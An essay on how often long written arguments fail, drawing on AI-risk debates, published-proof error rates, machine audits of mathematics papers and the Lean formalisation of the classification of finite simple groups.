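# How reliable are long informal arguments about advanced AI risk?

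## How a long argument can fail, and how its conclusion can survive

Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are attempts to predict what machines more capable than people would do. Some people predict an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Others argue that the danger is remote or that the worry rests on a confusion. Nobody has yet dealt with a machine that outperforms humanity at everything, so both camps rely on long arguments in ordinary language, some of them book-length, and no reader can check an argument of that length the way an auditor checks a ledger.

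Every long argument about AI risk starts from premises, which it does not itself establish, and proceeds in steps, each inferring a new claim from earlier ones. The argument is sound if all its premises are true and every step follows. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one can have a true conclusion too. For example, a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method. Showing that an argument is unsound therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false. People who argue about AI make this mistake in both directions, taking a flaw in the case for catastrophe as proof of safety, or a flaw in some reassurance as a sign of danger.

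### Premises, steps and words

An argument can fail because it starts from a false premise. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He assumed that nothing inside the Earth was producing new heat, but radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about, was producing it. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake.

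An argument can also fail because a step does not follow, even if its premises are true. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that uses language-model agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. It demonstrates the software on a toy claim that x² is at least x for every real number x, supposedly because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. At x = ½ they have opposite signs, and ¼ is less than ½, so both the step and the claim are false. Real cases are subtler. A paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, called one result a direct consequence of an earlier theorem. But that theorem required a condition that fails for part of the range the new result covered, and the authors published a correction seven years later. Often a theorem is still true when its proof contains an error. Of three recent journal corrections that She and Wang cite, two left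 the theorem true, and in all three the error was in a single step.

Errors in published proofs are mostly of this second kind because mathematicians agree on their axioms and definitions before they start, and "continuous" means the same thing on the last page as on the first. A proof can still rely on a false theorem from an earlier paper, but most of the room for error is in the steps. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes about such errors, gives the example of David Hilbert's collected papers. The originals had so many mistakes that the publishers hired the young mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She spent three years on the work, and the theorems needed no major changes, except in one late paper that could not be saved. The essay argues that flawed proofs of true theorems far outnumber false theorems, perhaps because good mathematicians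 have a sense of what is true that does not depend on the written proof. If that is the explanation, it doesn't obviously carry over to AI. Mathematicians train their intuition on thousands of problems with known answers, and nobody has had such practice with superintelligent machines.

A verbal argument about AI can fail because a premise is false, because a step doesn't follow, or because a word changes its meaning partway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for AI catastrophe fails in the third way. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means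 more of the general intelligence humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and drop the foolish ones. In the second, it means skill at reaching whatever goal one has. On their reading, the premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, and in that case the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises need only skill at reaching goals. Imagine a machine built to maximise paperclips that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result, so in nearly every situation it will keep its goal, however clever it is. Häggström concedes that moral realism (the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are) leaves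 a question open. The reply does seem to keep the argument valid, but it depends on a premise about how such a machine would weigh its own goals, which a reader could dispute.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint. It says Bostrom's arguments show that a clever machine could have alien goals, but people then use the orthogonality thesis as though it showed something stronger. Critics of AI risk make the same kind of mistake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. It also says that Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. When such terms are blurred, a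 reader who accepts a claim about one can end up accepting a claim about another.

### What a computer can check

For steps, there is now a very good remedy. A formal proof is a proof written in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every inference. Many mathematicians write theirs in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean reference manual. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks each step, and de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, adds that users can export a proof and have it checked independently. The reader therefore has to trust the kernel, and can ignore whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. (The Lean manual does recommend extra precautions where somebody may be trying to mislead.)

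Somebody still has to translate the ordinary mathematics into Lean, and this step, called formalisation, brings back the trouble with words. A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 statements from one of the field's leading journals, which mathematicians formalised by hand and reviewed before AI models audited the files. Although the mathematicians' whole task was to get the statements right, the audit found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. In 7 other cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false as stated.

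A kernel also cannot test whether a premise about the world is true. Someone could write the argument about superintelligence in Lean, with its premises as hypotheses, and the proof might compile, but we would know no more than before about whether people could control such a machine.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose that an argument has n steps, each holds with probability r, and steps fail independently. All n steps then hold with probability rⁿ. For twenty steps, that is about 82% if r is 0.99, 36% if r is 0.95 and 12% if r is 0.90. An author who is right nineteen times out of twenty, which is a good record in most fields, should therefore expect a twenty-step argument to contain a mistake. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, note that even at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not.

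Multiplying the steps' probabilities to get rⁿ, where r is the reliability of each of n steps, gives a useful warning but a poor measurement, mainly because steps are rarely independent. The same author wrote all twenty, with the same training and blind spots. The probability that twenty steps at 95% each all hold can be anywhere from zero, if exactly one step fails in every possible case, to 95%, if the steps all hold or fail together. Independence gives 36%. Shared blind spots make errors cluster, so the true figure for a real argument is probably above rⁿ more often than below it.

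The chain rule for conditional probabilities avoids the assumption. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. For any claims at all,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier claims).

Suppose three claims each look 50% likely on their own. Multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the second claim is 80% likely given the first, and the third is 90% likely given the first two, the probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. This rule is exact, but people may put inaccurate numbers into it. The multiple-stage fallacy is the habit of reaching too low a probability by splitting an event into stages and misjudging the numbers.

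Viteri and DeDeo also object to rⁿ because real proofs are not chains. Authors argue for the same claim in several ways, and a conclusion with two separate lines of support can survive the loss of one. If the twenty steps at 95% are arranged as two independent lines of ten, either of which would be enough, the chance that both lines fail is about 16%, compared with 64% for the single chain. A conclusion can also support its premises, since a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 reassures us more about the axioms than about the sum. Viteri and DeDeo modelled how belief would spread through 48 computer-checked proofs and four works by human authors. With one error in a hundred at each step, their model gave about 99% belief in the four colour theorem, whose network contains more than 12,000 claims. A single chain of that length would almost certainly fail.

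But this model describes how people become confident, and Viteri and DeDeo say it fits false beliefs as well as true ones. Spinoza's *Ethics*, a seventeenth-century system of metaphysics laid out like geometry, scores about 91% in the model. Few philosophers today would consider Spinoza's conclusions that likely to be true. A dense web of claims that support one another can leave a reader very sure without being right, and that risk applies to some of the longer writings on AI.

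How the claims in an argument combine matters as much as how many there are. A conjunctive argument needs all of its claims to be true, so its conclusion can be no more probable than the least likely claim. In a disjunctive argument, any one claim is enough, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the most likely claim. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI catastrophe requires six conditions together as an example of the first, and Nate Soares's list of conditions that would each be sufficient as an example of the second. The same page calls both models simplifications, since a disaster might require either A and B together or C alone. Whether an argument is conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on which conclusion the author states. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, safety needs only one of them to go right, so a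 conjunctive argument for disaster is also a disjunctive argument for safety, and vice versa.

### What remains when the argument fails

Multiplying the steps correctly gives the probability that this particular argument holds. The conclusion might be true for some other reason, and Ord and colleagues supply the missing term. With C for the conclusion,

P(C) = P(C | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(C | not sound) × P(not sound).

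The twenty-step argument has a 36% chance of being sound, and if it is sound, its conclusion is certain. For a reader who gives the conclusion a 10% chance if the argument fails, P(C) is 1 × 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.64, or about 42%. For a reader who gives it 70% in that case, P(C) is about 81%. If somebody finds a fatal mistake, the chance that the argument is sound drops to zero, which leaves the first reader at 10% and the second at 70%.

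So refuting an argument returns readers to roughly the probability they would have given its conclusion without it, which may be far from zero. If very able people have spent years looking for a good argument and this was the best they could find, its failure is some evidence against the conclusion, but how much evidence needs a separate argument. People also don't agree on a starting probability for AI risk, and much of the apparent disagreement about an argument's steps is really about that probability.

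Ord and colleagues had reassuring arguments in mind. Suppose a report estimates the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That estimate assumes the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a flaw, given that Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports errors in 11.4% of the dynamical systems papers that an automated system examined. The same correction lowers a near-certain forecast of doom. It hardly matters for a careful physics paper unless the estimate is extreme, but it can matter for any estimate based on a long verbal argument, where the chance of failure may be a half or more.

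Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of it. A paper that formed a key part of the safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but nobody would be around to notice in places where they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after RHIC had been running for five years. They repaired the argument, and its conclusion survived, with a new bound below one in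 a trillion per year.

Physicists gave several backup arguments for the safety of the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. They argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, black holes made by the collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes could shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they could not. Even if they could, either a hole would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or similar holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this combination much stronger than any single argument, but still not enough. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below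 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for so low a figure. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that low. The weak point in the reasoning of Ord and colleagues is the chance of disaster given a flaw, about which, they admit, we have very little idea. Someone who thinks that chance is minuscule can accept their formula and go on running the collider.

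Ord and colleagues also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the estimate still rises about a hundredfold. This raises the question of where the doubting stops, which David Hume took up in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of demonstration are certain but the people applying them can make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". That much is hard to dispute, but Hume then argues that we must also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on, with each round weakening the original belief until nothing is left.

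The standard objection to Hume's argument, which goes back to Thomas Reid, is that a second look may support the first judgment and should then strengthen it. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, suggests that Hume wrongly treated repeated checks like a bet on four horses that all have to win, which becomes less likely to succeed with each horse added. A story, by contrast, becomes more credible with each extra witness who supports it, even one only slightly more likely than not to tell the truth. Millican adds that nobody is obliged to keep assessing their own assessments without some record to consult. A person who gets 95% of quadratic equations right has good reason to pay $50 to insure a $1,000 answer, but usually has no data on how well they estimate their own accuracy. Checking a proof a second time is more like calling another witness,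 so long as the second reader does not simply repeat the first one's mistake.

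## How often published proofs are wrong

Published mathematics is a good place to measure how often careful written arguments fail, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a mistake and one counterexample can settle a dispute. Few people have tried to measure this, and their figures run from under 1% of papers to almost two thirds. Much of that spread arises because some researchers count all flawed proofs, even when the theorem is true, while others count only false theorems. Flawed proofs must be at least as common as false theorems, because every proof of a false theorem is flawed (if we include proofs that rely on a false result from another paper).

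### One careful reviewer

*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) examines all 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews newly published papers. Bergman read the proofs closely, which few of its reviewers did. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error. In 11 of them, 13% of the 84, Bergman had found that a result was incorrect. In the other 17, he had found something wrong in a proof but did not report that the result was false.

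Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, counted as an error any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author had believed to be correct. He meant to exclude typos and anything easy to fix, so he had to guess what each author had believed. He admits that this is subjective, but he is reassured that he found 17 errors in the first 51 reviews both times he classified them, about 25 years apart. This is weaker support than it seems, because on the second pass he couldn't decide about one review and put it with the error-free ones to make the totals match.

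Bergman's 84 papers were not a random sample. They all came from one small field, and one man read them. Even a random sample with the same result would only place the true rate between about 24% and 44%. Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, points out that authors in that field might be unusually careless, or that the choice of papers sent to Bergman might have skewed the count. Lamport also published no list of the errors, so a sceptic has to redo the whole exercise.

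Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should differ much. Bernstein suggests they might, because in some areas people make progress by combining many existing results, and such a proof fails if any of those results is wrong. Of the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed, eight had incorrect results, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. Inherited errors are a bigger worry for a result assembled from hundreds of papers, such as the classification of finite simple groups.

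Lamport's figure is easy to misstate. In a few talks over about ten years, Lamport himself said that a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems. He apologised in *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The rate for incorrect theorems alone is less than half that.

Lamport's figure of one third also gives a rough idea of how reliable a mathematician's individual steps are. Suppose a typical paper has a hundred steps that matter (a guess) and two thirds of papers contain no serious error. If errors were independent, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. A twenty-step argument with equally reliable steps would contain no serious error about 92% of the time, compared with 36% if each step were 95% reliable. A third of papers can therefore contain serious errors even when mathematicians work very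 carefully. Verbal arguments about AI are unlikely to have a lower error rate per step.

### The corrections that journals print

Joseph Grcar counted published corrections in 2013, and Bernstein reports that in almost every area of mathematics, well under 1% of papers had received an erratum. Taken at face value, that implies an error rate at most a thirtieth of the one Lamport's count suggests.

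A published correction requires somebody to notice the mistake and report it, and a journal willing to print it. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, give several reasons to think this rarely happens. Grcar found that mathematics journals print corrections less often than journals in other fields, partly, he thought, because they lack editorial policies inviting them. Some journals privately advise authors to post corrections on their own websites. A mathematician named Hill sent one journal counterexamples to a published paper. By Hill's account, the journal printed a "correction" that left out many of the flaws and added a new mistake.

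Referees don't reliably catch errors before publication either. Frans and Kosolosky describe a survey in which Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove asked 27 journal editors how much of a paper's proofs a referee should check in detail. Of the eleven who replied, five said all of them and six said some. One of the five added that in practice checking some would be good enough. Readers often assume that the referees checked the proofs. When an interviewer asked one professor about checking whether proofs are correct, the professor replied, "If it is in a journal, I assume it is."

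Bernstein is less sure that low correction rates hide high error rates. Mathematicians may really make fewer mistakes than other scientists, he suggests, since a complete proof can in theory be recognised by logic alone. In early 2025 he thought that the evidence could not rule out an error rate below 1% or one above 50%. (Frans and Kosolosky also repeat a statement from 1972 by a mathematician called Davis that half of all published proofs contain errors, but they give no count to support it.)

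How many errors people find depends on how hard they look. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model about 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier. So within four days of a very public release, people had found problems in about 2% of the manuscripts, already more than the share of journal papers that ever get a correction. They had probably not found them all by then.

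Bernstein proposes settling the question by drawing 100 papers at random and publishing, for each one, either a computer-checked proof or a counterexample to one of its steps. If Bergman's 84 papers had been a random sample, the 28 errors would have refuted a 1% error rate, since the odds against finding so many at that rate would be about 10³⁴ to one. Bernstein would count any false claim in a proof as an error, even one that is easy to repair, because in his view people need to be able to trust theorems as written. The error rate could be well above Lamport's by that standard.

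### Audits by machine

Language models have made it practical to check thousands of papers for errors. In the largest audit, Rivin built a system with the help of GPT-5 and Claude and ran it on papers from arXiv, an online archive where mathematicians post their work, often before peer review. The share of papers with detected errors was 13.6% in history and overview, 11.4% in dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 6.1% in category theory and 3.6% in geometric topology. The share across all five fields was about 10%.

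Rivin suggests that fields with more explicit calculation may produce more errors. Some fields may also be easier for the system to judge, and Rivin mentions evidence of this for category theory, where the system's own proofs usually matched the published ones.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Rivin's abstract gives a total of over 37,000 papers and the conclusion gives over 65,000, while the table of results adds up to about 49,000. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. More seriously, Rivin reports no false-alarm rate. Seven of the papers with detected errors were by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and for four of those the verdict was that both Euler and the system were wrong. In one of them, the counterexample offered against Euler uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which supposedly have "unbounded gaps",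 although the gaps are never larger than 2. The audit also counts flawed proofs and false theorems together, so even a perfect version of it would not give a separate rate for each.

A study for MathArena, which evaluates AI models on mathematics, used a more precise method. Tim Gehrunger, one of its authors, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. In an "edge" case, the theorem fails as literally stated but its intended meaning is clear, such as when a formula fails for zero. A "minor" error is easy to fix, and a "major" one requires reworking a central claim.

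| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier group, 64% of papers had a main theorem that was false if read literally. A careful author could fix most of these theorems with a small change to the statement, but about 39 papers had serious problems.

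The fall from 6% to 1.5% is based on only two papers with major errors in the later group. If nothing had changed, there should have been about eight, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been around 1%, so something probably did change. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they now do this before posting, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged some use of AI. He also suggests that newer papers are partly written by AI, and that models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments.

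The literature is getting better if authors are fixing their mistakes, but it may be no better than before if the mistakes have become harder for a model to spot. If authors are fixing mistakes by checking their drafts with a model similar to the auditor's, the remaining errors are mostly ones that such models miss, so the new figure of 1.5% is best read as a minimum.

A search for counterexamples cannot find a flawed proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. It is also poorly suited to some false theorems, such as those claiming that some object exists, because refuting them takes a proof that no such object exists rather than a single example. The model may also miss counterexamples that do exist. The 6% is therefore a low estimate of serious false theorems, and it is little help in estimating the number of flawed proofs.

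### The best journals

The papers in these audits came from across mathematics, and many had never been refereed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* gives evidence about the top of the profession. Seven of its 50 statements (14%) were false because they lacked an assumption. This is the same kind of fault as MathArena's edge cases, which affected 28% of the earlier arXiv papers.

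For example, a theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials fails when the degree is 2. A result by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao holds only if a certain set has at least one member, but they didn't state this condition. The team's human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, one of which had "least" where the author meant "greatest". Experts overlook such mistakes because they know what the author meant.

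The dataset also gives unusually strong evidence that the theorems themselves are true. After correcting the statements, the team published them without proofs and invited others to prove them in Lean. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. If the formal statements are faithful, those 40 theorems are true. Their published proofs could still be wrong, because a formal proof can repair a gap or take a different route. Nobody had yet proved the other ten in Lean, but that is not evidence that they are false.

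The dataset may make the journal look more reliable than it is, because the team began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. The team rated 36 of the 50 at the lowest level of difficulty and included none of the 74 papers at the two highest levels. Theorems about more complicated objects may well be wrong more often. The 11 faulty formal versions are not evidence of errors in the papers, because the formalisers introduced those mistakes.

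### False alarms and missed errors

An automated checker can overestimate the error rate by flagging correct papers, or underestimate it by missing errors. Suppose that 50 papers in a thousand have a false main theorem, and a checker catches 30 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It will flag about 78 papers, most of which are correct. If real errors were rarer, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flagged papers.

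*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted? (2026)* describes a test in which three open models read articles from eight journals and judged whether each had "clear errors". All three reported such errors in most of the articles, and one, Gemma 3 27B, did so in nearly all of them. The rate depended far more on the model than on the journal, so it mainly reflects how readily each model reports errors.

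More capable systems do better but still make mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. To measure what the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of papers that members of the team had co-written. The system found 60% of them, including two thirds of the mathematical errors.

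The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, but even a wrong cross-reference counted. It flagged something potentially substantive in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared. Deciding which mistakes mattered was difficult. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the system classified 76 as substantive and the human checkers classified 86, but they agreed on only 62. *K2-Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

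*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which models checked papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. If a model flagged anything other than that mistake, the test counted it as a false alarm, though it might have been a real error that the authors never noticed. The test's count of false alarms is therefore an upper limit.

The surest way to deal with false alarms is to check each one. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, ran a few dozen published papers through AI models. The models flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes in all five were real. One was in his own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the objects involved, although the theorem still seems to hold. Theorems in some of the other papers have counterexamples. He notes that checking a specific objection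 can take a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the models missed in the papers where they found nothing.

Language models used to check published proofs may have missed many errors. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). She and Wang did much better by combining language models with Lean. Their system found every published error in three statistics papers and raised no false alarms. But they already knew the corrections when they chose the papers, and they chose from papers whose proofs Lean's main library could mostly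 express.

Several reviewers can also miss the same gap. The algebra paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories (2026)* had been through several independent AI reviews when its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise it in Lean. By the next day, the attempt had exposed gaps in the arguments for two of the cases, and the model then repaired the arguments. A search for counterexamples would not have found these gaps, because they were in the proof rather than the result.

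Formalising a paper is therefore the best test for flawed proofs, provided someone records where the original argument failed. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) describes 20 fully formalised papers on economics and computation. Formalising them has so far revealed no fatal mistakes, though it has exposed minor bugs, unstated assumptions and some incorrect proofs of true theorems. This is encouraging, but 14 of the papers were Garg's own, and the other six were prominent and already widely read. Even in a random sample, finding no fatal mistakes in 20 papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

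### Two separate rates

A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a third of papers contain a seriously flawed proof. The upper figure is Lamport's, and since it comes from one reviewer in one field, the true rate could be higher. The lower figure is less certain. Rivin's overall rate is about 10%, and Castillo-Ramirez's is similar, at five papers out of a few dozen, but Rivin's figure includes an unknown number of false alarms and both will have missed some errors. Published corrections are much rarer, mostly because people seldom look for mistakes and publish what they find. If every false step counts, however easy it is to repair, probably more than half of recent arXiv papers contain a flawed proof, because a theorem that is false as written cannot have a valid proof.

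How often published theorems are false depends on how literally one reads them. At least one main theorem was false as written in 14% of the *Annals* sample and 64% of the earlier MathArena papers. If we count only errors that matter, the figures range from 1.5% in the later MathArena papers to 13% in Bergman's reviews. The 6% from the earlier MathArena group is probably the best single estimate, because it comes from 656 papers and readers can check each counterexample. The rate is probably lower in the very best journals.

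## The classification of finite simple groups: a 15,000-page proof checked by computer

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 15,000 pages in about 500 papers, and no single person ever fully understood it. If between a tenth and a third of mathematics papers contain a seriously flawed proof, the classification should depend on roughly 50 to 170 flawed papers. In October 2026 a company called Axiom Math finished translating the whole proof into Lean. The result is the best evidence available about how many mistakes a very long argument can contain while its conclusion is still true.

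### A complete list

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the collection. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be reversed by one of the 24. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. Each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

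Finding the groups on the list was hard, but much of the difficulty was in proving that the list is complete. The proof starts by supposing that some finite simple groups are missing and considers the smallest of them. As Testa (2026) explains in lecture slides, all the smaller groups inside it are built from groups on the list, and the task is to show that the missing group must be on the list too. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that such a group has an even number of elements. It must therefore contain an involution, an element that undoes itself, like a half-turn. Group theorists could then study the involution's centraliser, the smaller group of elements that give the same result whether they come before or after the involution, and use it to work out the structure of the whole group.

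About 100 mathematicians followed this strategy in more than 500 articles over several decades. They wrote for different purposes and often used different definitions, and many left out conditions they thought obvious. Daniel Gorenstein, who had set out a 16-step plan in 1972, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but nobody had published a full proof for the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a technical sense. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, note that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later had to repair another case that everyone had overlooked. Mathematicians had therefore relied for more than twenty years on a theorem that was true but not fully proved.

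### Twenty-four days in October

The fullest account of Axiom's project is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Axiom's staff divided the literature into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. From 2 October, dozens of AI agents claimed tasks, wrote proofs in Lean and handed unfinished prerequisites to other agents. They started with about 1.2 million lines from the project of Nie and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who had already formalised major parts of the classification. After 24 days Axiom had about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

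Early on, the agents kept writing proofs that relied on unproved assumptions. 机器之心 compares this to asking for a proof that a bridge can carry heavy lorries and getting one that assumes the piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the inferences were valid, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on the assumptions. People make the same mistake in ordinary prose, where it is much harder to find because no software lists the assumptions behind a paragraph.

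The finished proof has no unproved placeholders and uses only Lean's standard axioms, so the main remaining doubt is whether its final statement is the classification. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. About 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, determine what the statement means, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If somebody had defined the Monster incorrectly, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

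This is good evidence that the list is complete, but not that every entry belongs on it. The final theorem is that every finite simple group matches something on the list, which would still be true if the list included a few spurious entries. Axiom describes the review of its code as a self-assessment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, independent experts say they are satisfied with the work.

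### A false claim from 1986

The worst problem the agents found was in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main tools in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the terms. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside G, and it is normal if it can be factored out when breaking G down.) G is unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G), where C(t) is the centraliser of t. The theorem classifies the groups in which this can happen, and mathematicians use it to infer the structure of a whole group from one small part.

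A proof John Walter published in 1986 relied on the claim that a certain operation, applied to any group in a particular family, yields only simple groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample. Applied to PSL₂(49), a group made from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements, the operation can yield PSL₂(7), which is outside Walter's family. The claim had stood for 40 years, even though PSL₂(49) has only 58,800 elements, which is tiny for this subject.

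Axiom consulted Ronald Solomon and Richard Lyons, two of the group theorists behind the original classification. A theory that Solomon developed in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result, "preservation of simple tops", which filled the gap. After the project, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used the older methods and didn't need the new result. So the Unbalanced Group Theorem was true, and the ideas needed to prove it had existed for decades.

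The agents also found a false lemma in the books that Aschbacher and Smith wrote to close the quasithin gap. The lemma states that two quantities are always equal, but for the group SL₂(5) one of them is 1 when the equation requires 2. Changing the equation to an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later part of the proof had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

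### Hundreds of errors, or 96, or 34

Reports on the project give very different error counts. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies. Quanta Magazine reports 96 errors in 47 published papers. Axiom's own announcement gives 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record.

The three counts are probably of different things. The hundreds of problems include typos, wrong table entries and forgotten conditions, and Axiom says most were of this sort. The 34 are departures from the literature that the team had to resolve before it could finish. The 96 appear to be errors in the published papers, whether or not they caused much trouble, but no published account explains how they overlap with the 34.

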